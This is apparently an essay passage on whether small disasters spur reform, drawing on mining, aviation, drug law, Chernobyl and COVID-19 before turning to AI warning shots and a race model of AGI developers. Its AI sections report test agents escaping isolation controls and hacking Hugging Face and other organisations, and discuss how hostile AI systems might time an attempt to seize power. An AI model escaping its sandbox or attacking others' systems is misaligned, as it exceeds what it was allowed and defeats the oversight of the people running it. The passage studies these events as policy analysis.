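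Organisations learned much less from small failures and near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA hardly investigated. In January 2003 foam struck Columbia during its launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). He wants organisations to study small failures while they can, though he doesn't advise seeking failures out in order to learn.

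Airline records make it possible to test which accidents are worth studying. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. It sorted the causes into 23 categories and scored each airline on how varied its causes had been over the previous three years. The paper compared these scores with each airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, which averaged about four per 100,000 departures.

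The variety of causes across an airline's past events mattered far more than the number of events. An increase in variety of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much airlines differ) was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of past events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer, and that effect was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for variety.

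An airline executive's story suggests why. One of the airline's pilots had an accident because he took off without de-icing. Within a year, mechanics forgot to replace covers on another plane's engines, which lost their oil in flight. Managers would have been tempted to blame an individual for either event alone, but the two together led the airline to notice that it was pressing everybody to leave on time.

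Haunschild and Sullivan also found that airlines whose past events had been more severe later had more of them. This might only mean that badly run airlines have worse accidents, and the relationship was reversed among airlines with few types of aircraft. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that airlines learn more from an accident simply because it is more severe.

People usually learn more from a single large accident than from a single small one. By Madsen's figures, a fatal accident did as much to prevent later deaths at the same mine as about 40 minor ones. But small accidents are much more common and have more varied causes, and organisations can study them without anyone having died.

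Each of the three studies tracks what one industry, such as mining or aviation, learned from its own disasters. The official wants legislators to respond to an accident at an old plant by regulating a different type of plant, which is more difficult. These figures don't show how often that happens.

### Escapes by luck

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments to find out why people ignore near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, escaped disaster by luck in another and failed in a third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

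In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone had the same information about the probability of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that escaping harm makes a danger feel smaller without giving people any reason to revise the odds.

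Later work found that a near miss can have the opposite effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguished a disaster that didn't happen from one that almost happened. They tested both descriptions in scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the event as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as one that almost happened took more precautions. In a 2016 study covering 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that American airlines improved after near misses that showed obvious signs of danger but not after other near misses.

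People usually read these experiments as a warning against complacency when nobody has been hurt. The experiments also raise a problem for the idea that a smaller disaster can teach people to avert a larger one, because the smaller disaster is itself a near miss for the larger one. After an accident that kills a hundred people, legislators could conclude that a far worse one almost happened, or equally that the industry has now had its serious accident, that most people survived it, and that the predictions of hundreds of thousands of deaths were exaggerated.

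### Two drug laws

American drug regulation is probably the best example of lasting reform prompted by disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The government could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

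Reformers had been trying to replace the old food and drug law since 1933, and the Senate had passed a bill some months before the deaths. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, and the law passed in 1938. A new law might have passed even without the disaster, but it probably would not have included that requirement.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world from the late 1950s. Very few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. For the United States it was almost entirely a near miss, but photographs of affected children in other countries made it alarming.

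Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. After newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill within three months, without his measures against high prices. The law required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing system had kept it off the American market, so this requirement was not the obvious remedy. It became law because it was already in Kefauver's bill.

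Economists still argue about whether this was the right lesson. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs would have been of little value and that discovery was already slowing down. The reforms did last. Unlike the coal miners' caution, they didn't depend on anybody's memory, because Congress had given an agency the power and the duty to enforce them.

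### Chernobyl

The company head in Russell's story chose Chernobyl as his model of a disaster that makes governments act. The explosion in April 1986 led to about 30 deaths within a few months. A group of United Nations agencies and governments later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

Engineers learned a good deal from Chernobyl. They modified the other Soviet reactors of the same design to make a runaway reaction less likely. Operators around the world founded an association to inspect one another's plants, and governments agreed to notify each other quickly about accidents. Some of this could have happened earlier. A smaller accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad in 1975 had exposed weaknesses in the design, but the Soviet authorities didn't pass the lessons on to the people running the other reactors.

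Many voters concluded more broadly that nuclear power was too dangerous to use. Italians voted against it in 1987, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang, in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), argue that Chernobyl slowed reactor construction, chiefly in democracies. They estimate that air pollution from the extra fossil fuel burned instead caused the loss of about 318 million expected years of life worldwide. By comparison, if radiation killed 4,000 people and each lost 40 years, the direct loss would be 160,000 years.

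The larger figure depends on how many reactors countries would have built without Chernobyl. American utilities had stopped ordering them by the end of the 1970s, when costs were rising, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and Three Mile Island had already frightened the public, so Chernobyl was not the only cause of the decline. But fossil fuels, especially coal, kill far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so Chernobyl caused additional deaths to the extent that it led countries to use fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. The evidence from a later accident is more direct. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's reactor closures after the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year there, mostly from air pollution.

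The break-even formula leaves out deaths like these. Someone who hoped for a disaster like Chernobyl to make nuclear power safer would have got safer reactors, but could still have been wrong about the number of lives saved.

### COVID-19

Before COVID-19, some countries had learned a lot from much smaller outbreaks. In 2015, Middle East respiratory syndrome infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government handled the outbreak badly, and afterwards it gave itself the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency and strengthened its contact tracing system. In early 2020, South Korea was testing on a large scale while the United States was still struggling to produce a working test. This is among the strongest cases for the value of a small disaster. South Koreans had a clear failure to correct and remained afraid of a similar virus for the next five years.

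The United States had its own warning in 2009, when a new strain of influenza spread around the world. The government distributed much of its reserve of protective masks and never fully replaced them. The pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused health authorities of exaggerating the danger.

COVID-19 killed far too many people to count as a small disaster. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. If the number of deaths determined how much governments learned, they would now be very well prepared for the next pandemic.

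Governments have made some progress. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, and amended rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks came into force that September. But negotiators left the hardest question, how countries will share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them, to a separate annex. They aimed to finish the annex by May 2026, and countries can't sign the agreement until WHO members have adopted it.

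In the United States, much of the response went in the opposite direction. By late 2021, legislators in at least 26 states had limited the powers of health officials, often because they thought lockdowns and mask rules had gone too far. In July 2025 the federal government rejected the amended international rules. The next month it cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines that were developed fastest. In January 2026 the country left the WHO.

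Supporters of these decisions would say that they, too, learned from the pandemic, and that the main danger it revealed was the power of governments and experts. People also disagree about whether the virus came from the wild animal trade or a laboratory, and so about what governments should have prevented. If a new virus deadlier than COVID-19 arrives while these policies are in place, the American response to the pandemic will probably have left the country less able to develop a vaccine quickly than if it had kept the projects going.

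### From the cases to a probability

This evidence suggests which facts would raise or lower the probability in the official's calculation, but it doesn't give her a percentage. The reforms of 1938, 1962, 1977 and 1990 all had organised supporters who were working on the problem before the disaster or took it up soon after. Except for the earthquakes, the disasters also had a culprit that was easy to identify. The official already has a proposal, and its three refusals don't make it hopeless, since reformers waited five years for the 1938 law. But operators will say that her accident proves only that old plants need shut-offs, and they will be right about the cause.

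If nobody has a proposal ready, the most likely result is a burst of attention followed by little change. People may take more care for a few years, as the miners did, but they tend to relax unless someone has turned the lesson into a rule that others must enforce. The larger disaster may be decades away, so caution that fades within five years may do almost nothing to prevent it.

Wrong lessons are common enough that nobody should put the chance of a backfire at zero, and they often accompany the right ones. Chernobyl led to safer reactors but also to more coal smoke, and COVID-19 led to a treaty text but also to weaker health departments. Even if the official gets her reform, the disaster may still backfire. Legislators might pass her rules for the new plants and then, feeling reassured, license three times as many plants.

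One careful reader of this evidence could put the chance of effective reform after her accident at 5 per cent, and another could put it at 30 per cent. Her break-even point, about 13 per cent, is between these estimates.

Examples that come easily to mind will push her towards the higher number. People remember the poisoned elixir largely because of the law that followed it. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed a million people or more, but it led to no famous reform and is largely forgotten outside medicine. Suppose that one disaster in ten leads to a good law, and that people remember all of those but only a tenth of the rest. More than half of the disasters they remember will have led to a good law, so someone who estimates from memory will put the chance about five times too high.

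There is some bias in the other direction too, because when engineers quietly correct a fault after a minor accident, the major accident they prevent goes unrecorded. This matters less for the official, who is counting on a vote in a legislature, since successful votes are recorded. A fairer estimate would start from a list of every accident of a given kind, regardless of what followed, as Birkland did when he compared hurricanes as well as oil spills.

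American legislators passed a remedy in 1938 after the elixir poisonings, but the same kind of poisoning continued for most of a century in countries that hadn't adopted the remedy or didn't enforce it. Medicines contaminated with diethylene glycol killed dozens of children in Haiti in 1996, about 70 in the Gambia in 2022, and at least 20 in India in 2025.

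## Whether an AI disaster would work as a warning

Mines, airlines and drug companies had many accidents to learn from, and none of those accidents could have wiped out humanity. AI may differ in both respects. People who count on a warning shot from AI assume that a smaller disaster will come before a larger one, and that governments will respond in a way that makes the larger one less likely. If either assumption is wrong, the chance that the smaller disaster leads to effective reform (q in the break-even formula) is close to zero.

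Until recently, the debate over whether an AI disaster would work as a warning relied almost entirely on imagined cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and politicians had to decide whether the break-in was a warning.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

An AI system that meant to seize power would have to judge when it was strong enough to succeed, which is very hard because success depends on how billions of people would react. If many systems make this judgement separately, the one that most overrates itself will act first. Suppose a thousand hostile systems each need ten years to prepare, and their estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest of a thousand such estimates is typically about three and a half years. The first attack would then come from a system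 that was far from ready, and people could shut down the others before they tried.

This argument weakens as the number of independent estimates falls. The first attack comes after about seven years on average with ten systems, and after more than eight with three. A few companies build the most capable AI, and each runs many copies of the same model, which would probably share the same misjudgements. The argument also depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to react between the first failed attack and the first successful one. But an AI system could cause a limited disaster without being hostile, if a criminal misused it or a careless business put it in charge of something it couldn't handle.

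Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accept that weaker systems may cause disasters but doubt that those disasters would help. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that an AI far more capable than people would not make a clumsy attack that left them time to respond, so any warning would come from a much less capable system. They also argue that the damage would not grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, for example, wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

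People could easily learn the wrong lesson from the failure of a weak AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping him, the companies might say that a more intelligent one would have noticed the trick. In either case the warning would backfire, because the response would bring more powerful AI sooner.

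Engineers might not learn much either. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, because its engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and according to If Anyone Builds It, they usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If that's right, developers might not know what to repair after an AI accident, even if it alarmed everyone.

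A warning can also come too late. At least one researcher has said that he would change his mind if an AI took control of a data centre, but by then people might be unable to take the data centre back. If someone used AI to start a severe pandemic, governments could be too overwhelmed to regulate anything while AI companies carried on working.

### Whether people would recognise it

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster, and she also thinks the hope is mistaken about how people react to one. In her view, an event works as a warning only if it meets three conditions:

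- It gives people information that they already knew would mean AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- They can quickly recognise it as that information.
- It points to an appropriate next step.

She illustrates this with an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and the hospitals' lawyers look for the explanation that best protects their clients. A relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Some who accept the true cause start a debate about whether the patients should have been on life support.

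Elmore chose a disaster with an unusually well-hidden cause. People would find it much harder to mistake the cause of an attack by armed drones, but her first condition matters even when the cause is obvious. Her example of a warning that worked is ChatGPT. She had studied the arguments about whether computers could ever master human language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she quickly concluded that AI could surpass people in her lifetime. Within months she had left her job to campaign. Investors saw the same ability and put billions of dollars into building more powerful systems.

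Her conditions fit Birkland's finding about focusing events, that organised groups with a proposal ready gain most from a disaster. They also reduce how much of the response can be credited to the disaster, because a legislature that understands the danger well enough to recognise the warning might have acted without it.

Other advocates of a halt to AI development give a longer list of conditions. They say the event must be likely, and must happen early enough to leave time for a response. It must be visceral, so that people feel it instead of just reading about it, and sudden, so that they don't gradually get used to it. It must also be unexpected, or nobody will have a reason to change their mind. People must attribute it to AI and turn against AI development because of it. Finally, somebody must have a workable policy ready.

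A pandemic made with AI's help would frighten people, but they might never connect it with AI. A virus designed with AI might look natural, so its origin might stay in dispute, as COVID-19's has. AI would probably also help to develop the vaccine, so the public might want more AI.

A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to attribute. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol. An attack in Ukraine in 2015 was more sophisticated and cut off power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression abroad. This suggests that disruption to daily life alarms people more than a clever attack does. Even so, governments might respond to an AI cyberattack mainly by buying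 AI for defence.

The eight conditions aren't independent, since a very large disaster would probably be visceral, sudden and unexpected all at once. The chance of meeting all eight is therefore probably higher than the product of their separate chances, which would be only about 6 per cent if each had a 70 per cent chance. Nobody has tested the list against past reforms to see whether all eight conditions are necessary.

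People who expect more from warning shots say that some shocks would be too large to ignore. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, and passengers still go through the airport checks that followed. An AI that deliberately killed people would probably cause more fear than an accident with the same death toll, and a series of such attacks would be hard to explain away. AI also threatens politicians themselves, whereas most politicians who ignored earlier dangers could expect to survive them. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this argument. The American and Soviet governments understood the danger early and both said they wanted disarmament, but they couldn't agree on terms and built tens of thousands of warheads.

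Yudkowsky and Soares also use September 11 as an example, but they emphasise that the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban.

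Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and his colleagues asked people sceptical of AI risk what would change their minds. These sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent. They would raise it only to 0.25 per cent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Some of the sceptics may have raised their estimate so little for the deadly incidents because they assumed that governments would respond strongly to so many deaths and thereby reduce the remaining danger.

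### Why a warning may not slow a race

Competitors may also recognise a warning and keep racing anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who each want to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

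**leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**follower = SπV − (1 − π)D**

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- I is the cost of the leader's investment.

The term (1 − π)D is in both lines because a catastrophe would harm the follower as much as the leader. A player choosing whether to lead or follow compares the two lines, so that term cancels out. If the follower gets nothing (S = 0), leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the cost of war counts only against striking first, and a higher cost makes a first strike less attractive.

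In an invented example, V is 100, S is 0, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000. A warning shot then convinces both players that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought.

| | Before the warning (D = 1,000) | After the warning (D = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −130 | −330 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |
| Advantage of leading if each player thinks its rival is less safe | 170 | 270 |

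Both players expect a loss, so both would do better if nobody deployed AGI and each got zero. But leading is still worth 70 more than following, and the warning doesn't change that. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which players deploy despite expecting a loss. With these numbers, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and the warning raises the upper limit to 512.5.

The last row of the table shows how a warning could speed up the race. Here each player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70 per cent chance. Letting the rival go first means accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, which matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. The players who most fear a disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan believes that several real companies reason like this, and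 gives Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as examples.

A loss that fell only on the leader would not cancel out. With the example's payoffs from before the warning, a penalty of more than 350 for deploying an AGI that turned out to be unsafe would make following better than leading. Promising the follower at least 44 per cent of the prize would also remove the advantage of leading. Tan concludes that a warning shot will slow the race only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs in one of these ways. Developers would have to pay the penalty in advance as a deposit, because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan admits that no company or country could afford a deposit equal to the full cost of the catastrophe.

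The conclusion depends most on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will go ahead. In the original example, a player who trusted its rival to wait would wait too, because zero is better than −130. Tan cites a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals can choose whether to race at all. In that model, cooperation can be stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, so a warning that raised D could make an agreement possible. Tan replies that the race has already begun. The equations rest on an assumption about whether the United States and China could still trust each other to stop, which is a question of diplomacy and inspection.

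Tan also assumes that the warning changes only what players believe about D. An accident might instead convince them that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which would lower their estimates of π. This would reduce the advantage of leading, but in the example both players' estimates would have to fall from 80 per cent to below 10 per cent before following became better. The result also depends on the assumption that the follower gets almost nothing, which is plausible if the first AGI gives its owner lasting control over everybody else, but much less so if a rival can catch up a few months later.

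Unlike the players in the model, AI companies have to obey the law. A government can impose the same rules on every company in its territory, so a warning could persuade legislators to slow the companies down even if it gave no company a reason to stop on its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI admitted that some of its models had got round the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, according to a former software developer's article in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face,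 later said that up to 700 agents had worked together on the attack but had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which its models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had written that AI systems tried to escape only occasionally and in contrived laboratory settings, that people had responded with indifference, and that by the time an attempt succeeded it would be too late. The agents in July did escape, and it was not too late to stop them. This is some evidence for the view that weaker systems will fail first. But the agents weren't trying to take over the world, so the break-in is little guide to how a far more capable system with that aim would behave.

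The incident was a better warning than Elmore's hospital deaths in one way, because the company responsible confirmed that its AI had done it. Its weakness as a warning was that hardly anyone felt the effects, since nobody died or had to queue for petrol.

People drew very different lessons even after the cause was established. The former developer was alarmed that software could escape from a test, but he remained unconvinced by most predictions of doom and argued that governments should prepare workers for losing their jobs. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. Wolf was concerned that safety restrictions on commercial AI models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and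 run itself. He accepts that open models can also help attackers. If governments learned only that defenders need fewer restrictions, the incident could make later attacks easier.

After a rogue AI model attacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted companies to have to disclose attacks by AI agents. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he stopped short of supporting a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model that had escaped control. By September he was saying that existing cybercrime laws were probably enough, according to Bolt (2026) in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*.

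### What companies and governments did

The companies responded first. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The anonymous company head in Russell's story believed that no company could stop alone. These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks, but it loses much less of its lead that way than by stopping for good.

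Many people in the industry also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Common Dreams, they asked the American government to lead in creating an international body to slow AI development. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in Britain. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, though some would help the industry grow.

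In late September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation. In Tan's model, a promise that a company can break without penalty would not change the payoffs.

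Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. A country reasons this way when it expects its rival to go ahead regardless. Congress also did little. Shortly before the November elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a weak one on the cost of electricity for AI.

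Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Union's AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, but may not cover similar incidents in future. A warning should help legislators find gaps like this, which they can close without first agreeing about superintelligence.

### What changed by December

The November elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

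The exit poll doesn't establish that the break-in alarmed the country, because it combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effect on electricity bills and the environment. Someone who voted against a data centre near their home may never have heard of Hugging Face. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on infrastructure permits that would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. That could be a good law, but it wouldn't make it harder for an AI agent to escape.

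In September, 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about as many wanted it to protect workers. Both results come from a single survey taken after the break-in, so they can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind. Pollsters would need answers to the same questions from before July to measure that.

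The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. If the break-in influenced these answers, people may have learned from it that AI is good at hacking, but not that it could one day permanently escape human control. Still, a third of the population is a lot of people to hold a belief that was until recently confined to a small group of researchers and science fiction fans.

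In November, a spying scandal in the AI chip industry took over part of the debate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how it strengthened support in both parties for tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. Such controls might slow Chinese AI development, but legislators wanted them because of the scandal and an existing dispute about exports. By December, new AI laws had several possible causes, and it would be very hard to say how much the break-in had contributed.

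Legislators are nonetheless closer to regulating the most powerful AI systems than they were in the spring. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers how AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants the bill to leave stronger state laws in force. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new law would have to survive a presidential veto. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

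Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, predicted in September that governments would do nothing "until the AI starts killing people", though he said it would be much better to start earlier. Governments' record since then doesn't prove him right, because five months is a short time for legislation. Congress took more than a year after the Exxon Valdez spill to pass the Oil Pollution Act. The response to an incident without deaths also can't show what legislators would do after one that killed a thousand people. They might ban the most dangerous research within weeks, or blame one company and give the others more money for defence.

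If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the break-in may not be the only reason. One of the bills now before Congress, which would require the developers of the most advanced AI to manage its risks, dates from June 2026, the month before the agents got out.

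## Whether the conduct is causing harm or only allowing it

Suppose the official's estimates are right, and leaving the shut-off order unsigned would save more lives than would be lost. If someone accused her of killing the workers, she could answer that a mistake by the plants' operators would start the accident, and that she would only have failed to prevent it. Many philosophers think the difference between causing harm and allowing it matters a great deal, though they disagree about why it matters and which conduct counts as allowing.

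### Why doing harm needs more justification

Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the two men will die. Driving on seems permissible. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie. Pushing it would also save two people and lose one, but it seems wrong. The doctrine of doing and allowing explains the difference by holding that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

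Philippa Foot, whose 1967 paper began the modern debate, observed that we don't think buying a winter coat instead of giving the money to Oxfam is as bad as murdering someone to pay for the coat. Woollard argues that if there were no moral difference between causing harm and allowing it, morality would either permit far more than we suppose, including killing for the sake of our own projects, or demand far more, including constant sacrifice to save strangers.

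Another of Foot's examples resembles deliberately causing an instructive disaster. Rioters will kill five people unless a judge has an innocent man executed. Foot thought it would be wrong to execute him. The judge would be killing someone to change how a crowd behaves, much as an official would be killing people to change how a legislature votes if she ordered a test that she knew an old plant would fail.

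Foot explained the doctrine on the grounds that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, also appeals to rights in defending it. He argues that if others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, his body isn't really his own and belongs to the community. Likewise, if the agency could wreck a plant whenever the expected gains exceeded the losses, the workers' lives would be a public resource.

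Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain what is special about rights against interference, since people would also have some say over their bodies if we gave priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard tries to explain this with the idea of imposition. For something to belong to a person, others must not damage it or have an unlimited claim on its use. People therefore need protection from harm done by others, and they also need permission to allow some harm, or their bodies and belongings would always be at the service of whoever needed them most.

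Doing harm may still be permissible in some cases. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Derek Parfit used the case to argue that we have no reason to leave a threat on its course merely because it is already heading towards one group and not another. Frances Kamm replies that if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone, so killing still needs more justification than letting die. Either way, the official can't use the trolley case to defend causing an accident, because the bystander redirects a danger that already exists, whereas the official would create another and leave the new plants as dangerous as before.

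### Two cousins in two bathtubs

James Rachels (1975) tried to show that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and inferred that when killing is worse than letting die, some other factor must make it so. His *Killing and Starving to Death* applies this demanding conclusion to famine, and maintains that letting people die is just as bad as killing them.

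Some critics deny that Smith's and Jones's cases are morally equal. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith didn't have the option of letting him die. Hill thinks a third man who found his cousin drowning and chose to kill him rather than leave him would behave worse than either Smith or Jones. Kamm thinks that if killing the man responsible were the only way to bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

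Other critics accept that Smith and Jones are equally bad but deny that this settles whether the distinction between causing and allowing harm matters. Shelly Kagan's support on this point is useful because he himself rejects the distinction. He argues that a factor can matter in some cases without making a difference in every pair of cases, since moral considerations may not combine by simple addition.

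Quinn replies that the doctrine concerns how much justification an act needs, and that unjustifiably allowing harm can be just as bad as unjustifiably causing it. The police need less justification than your neighbours to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Smith and Jones may be equally bad because neither has any justification.

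Quinn's reply preserves the distinction between causing and allowing harm but does little to excuse the official. If her reasons for leaving the gap open are inadequate, the fact that she only allowed the deaths may not excuse her. She also resembles Jones more than she resembles someone who withholds money from a famine appeal, because she knows about the danger, could easily remove it, and sees an advantage in leaving it. Unlike Jones, she wants to save other people.

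### Where the line falls

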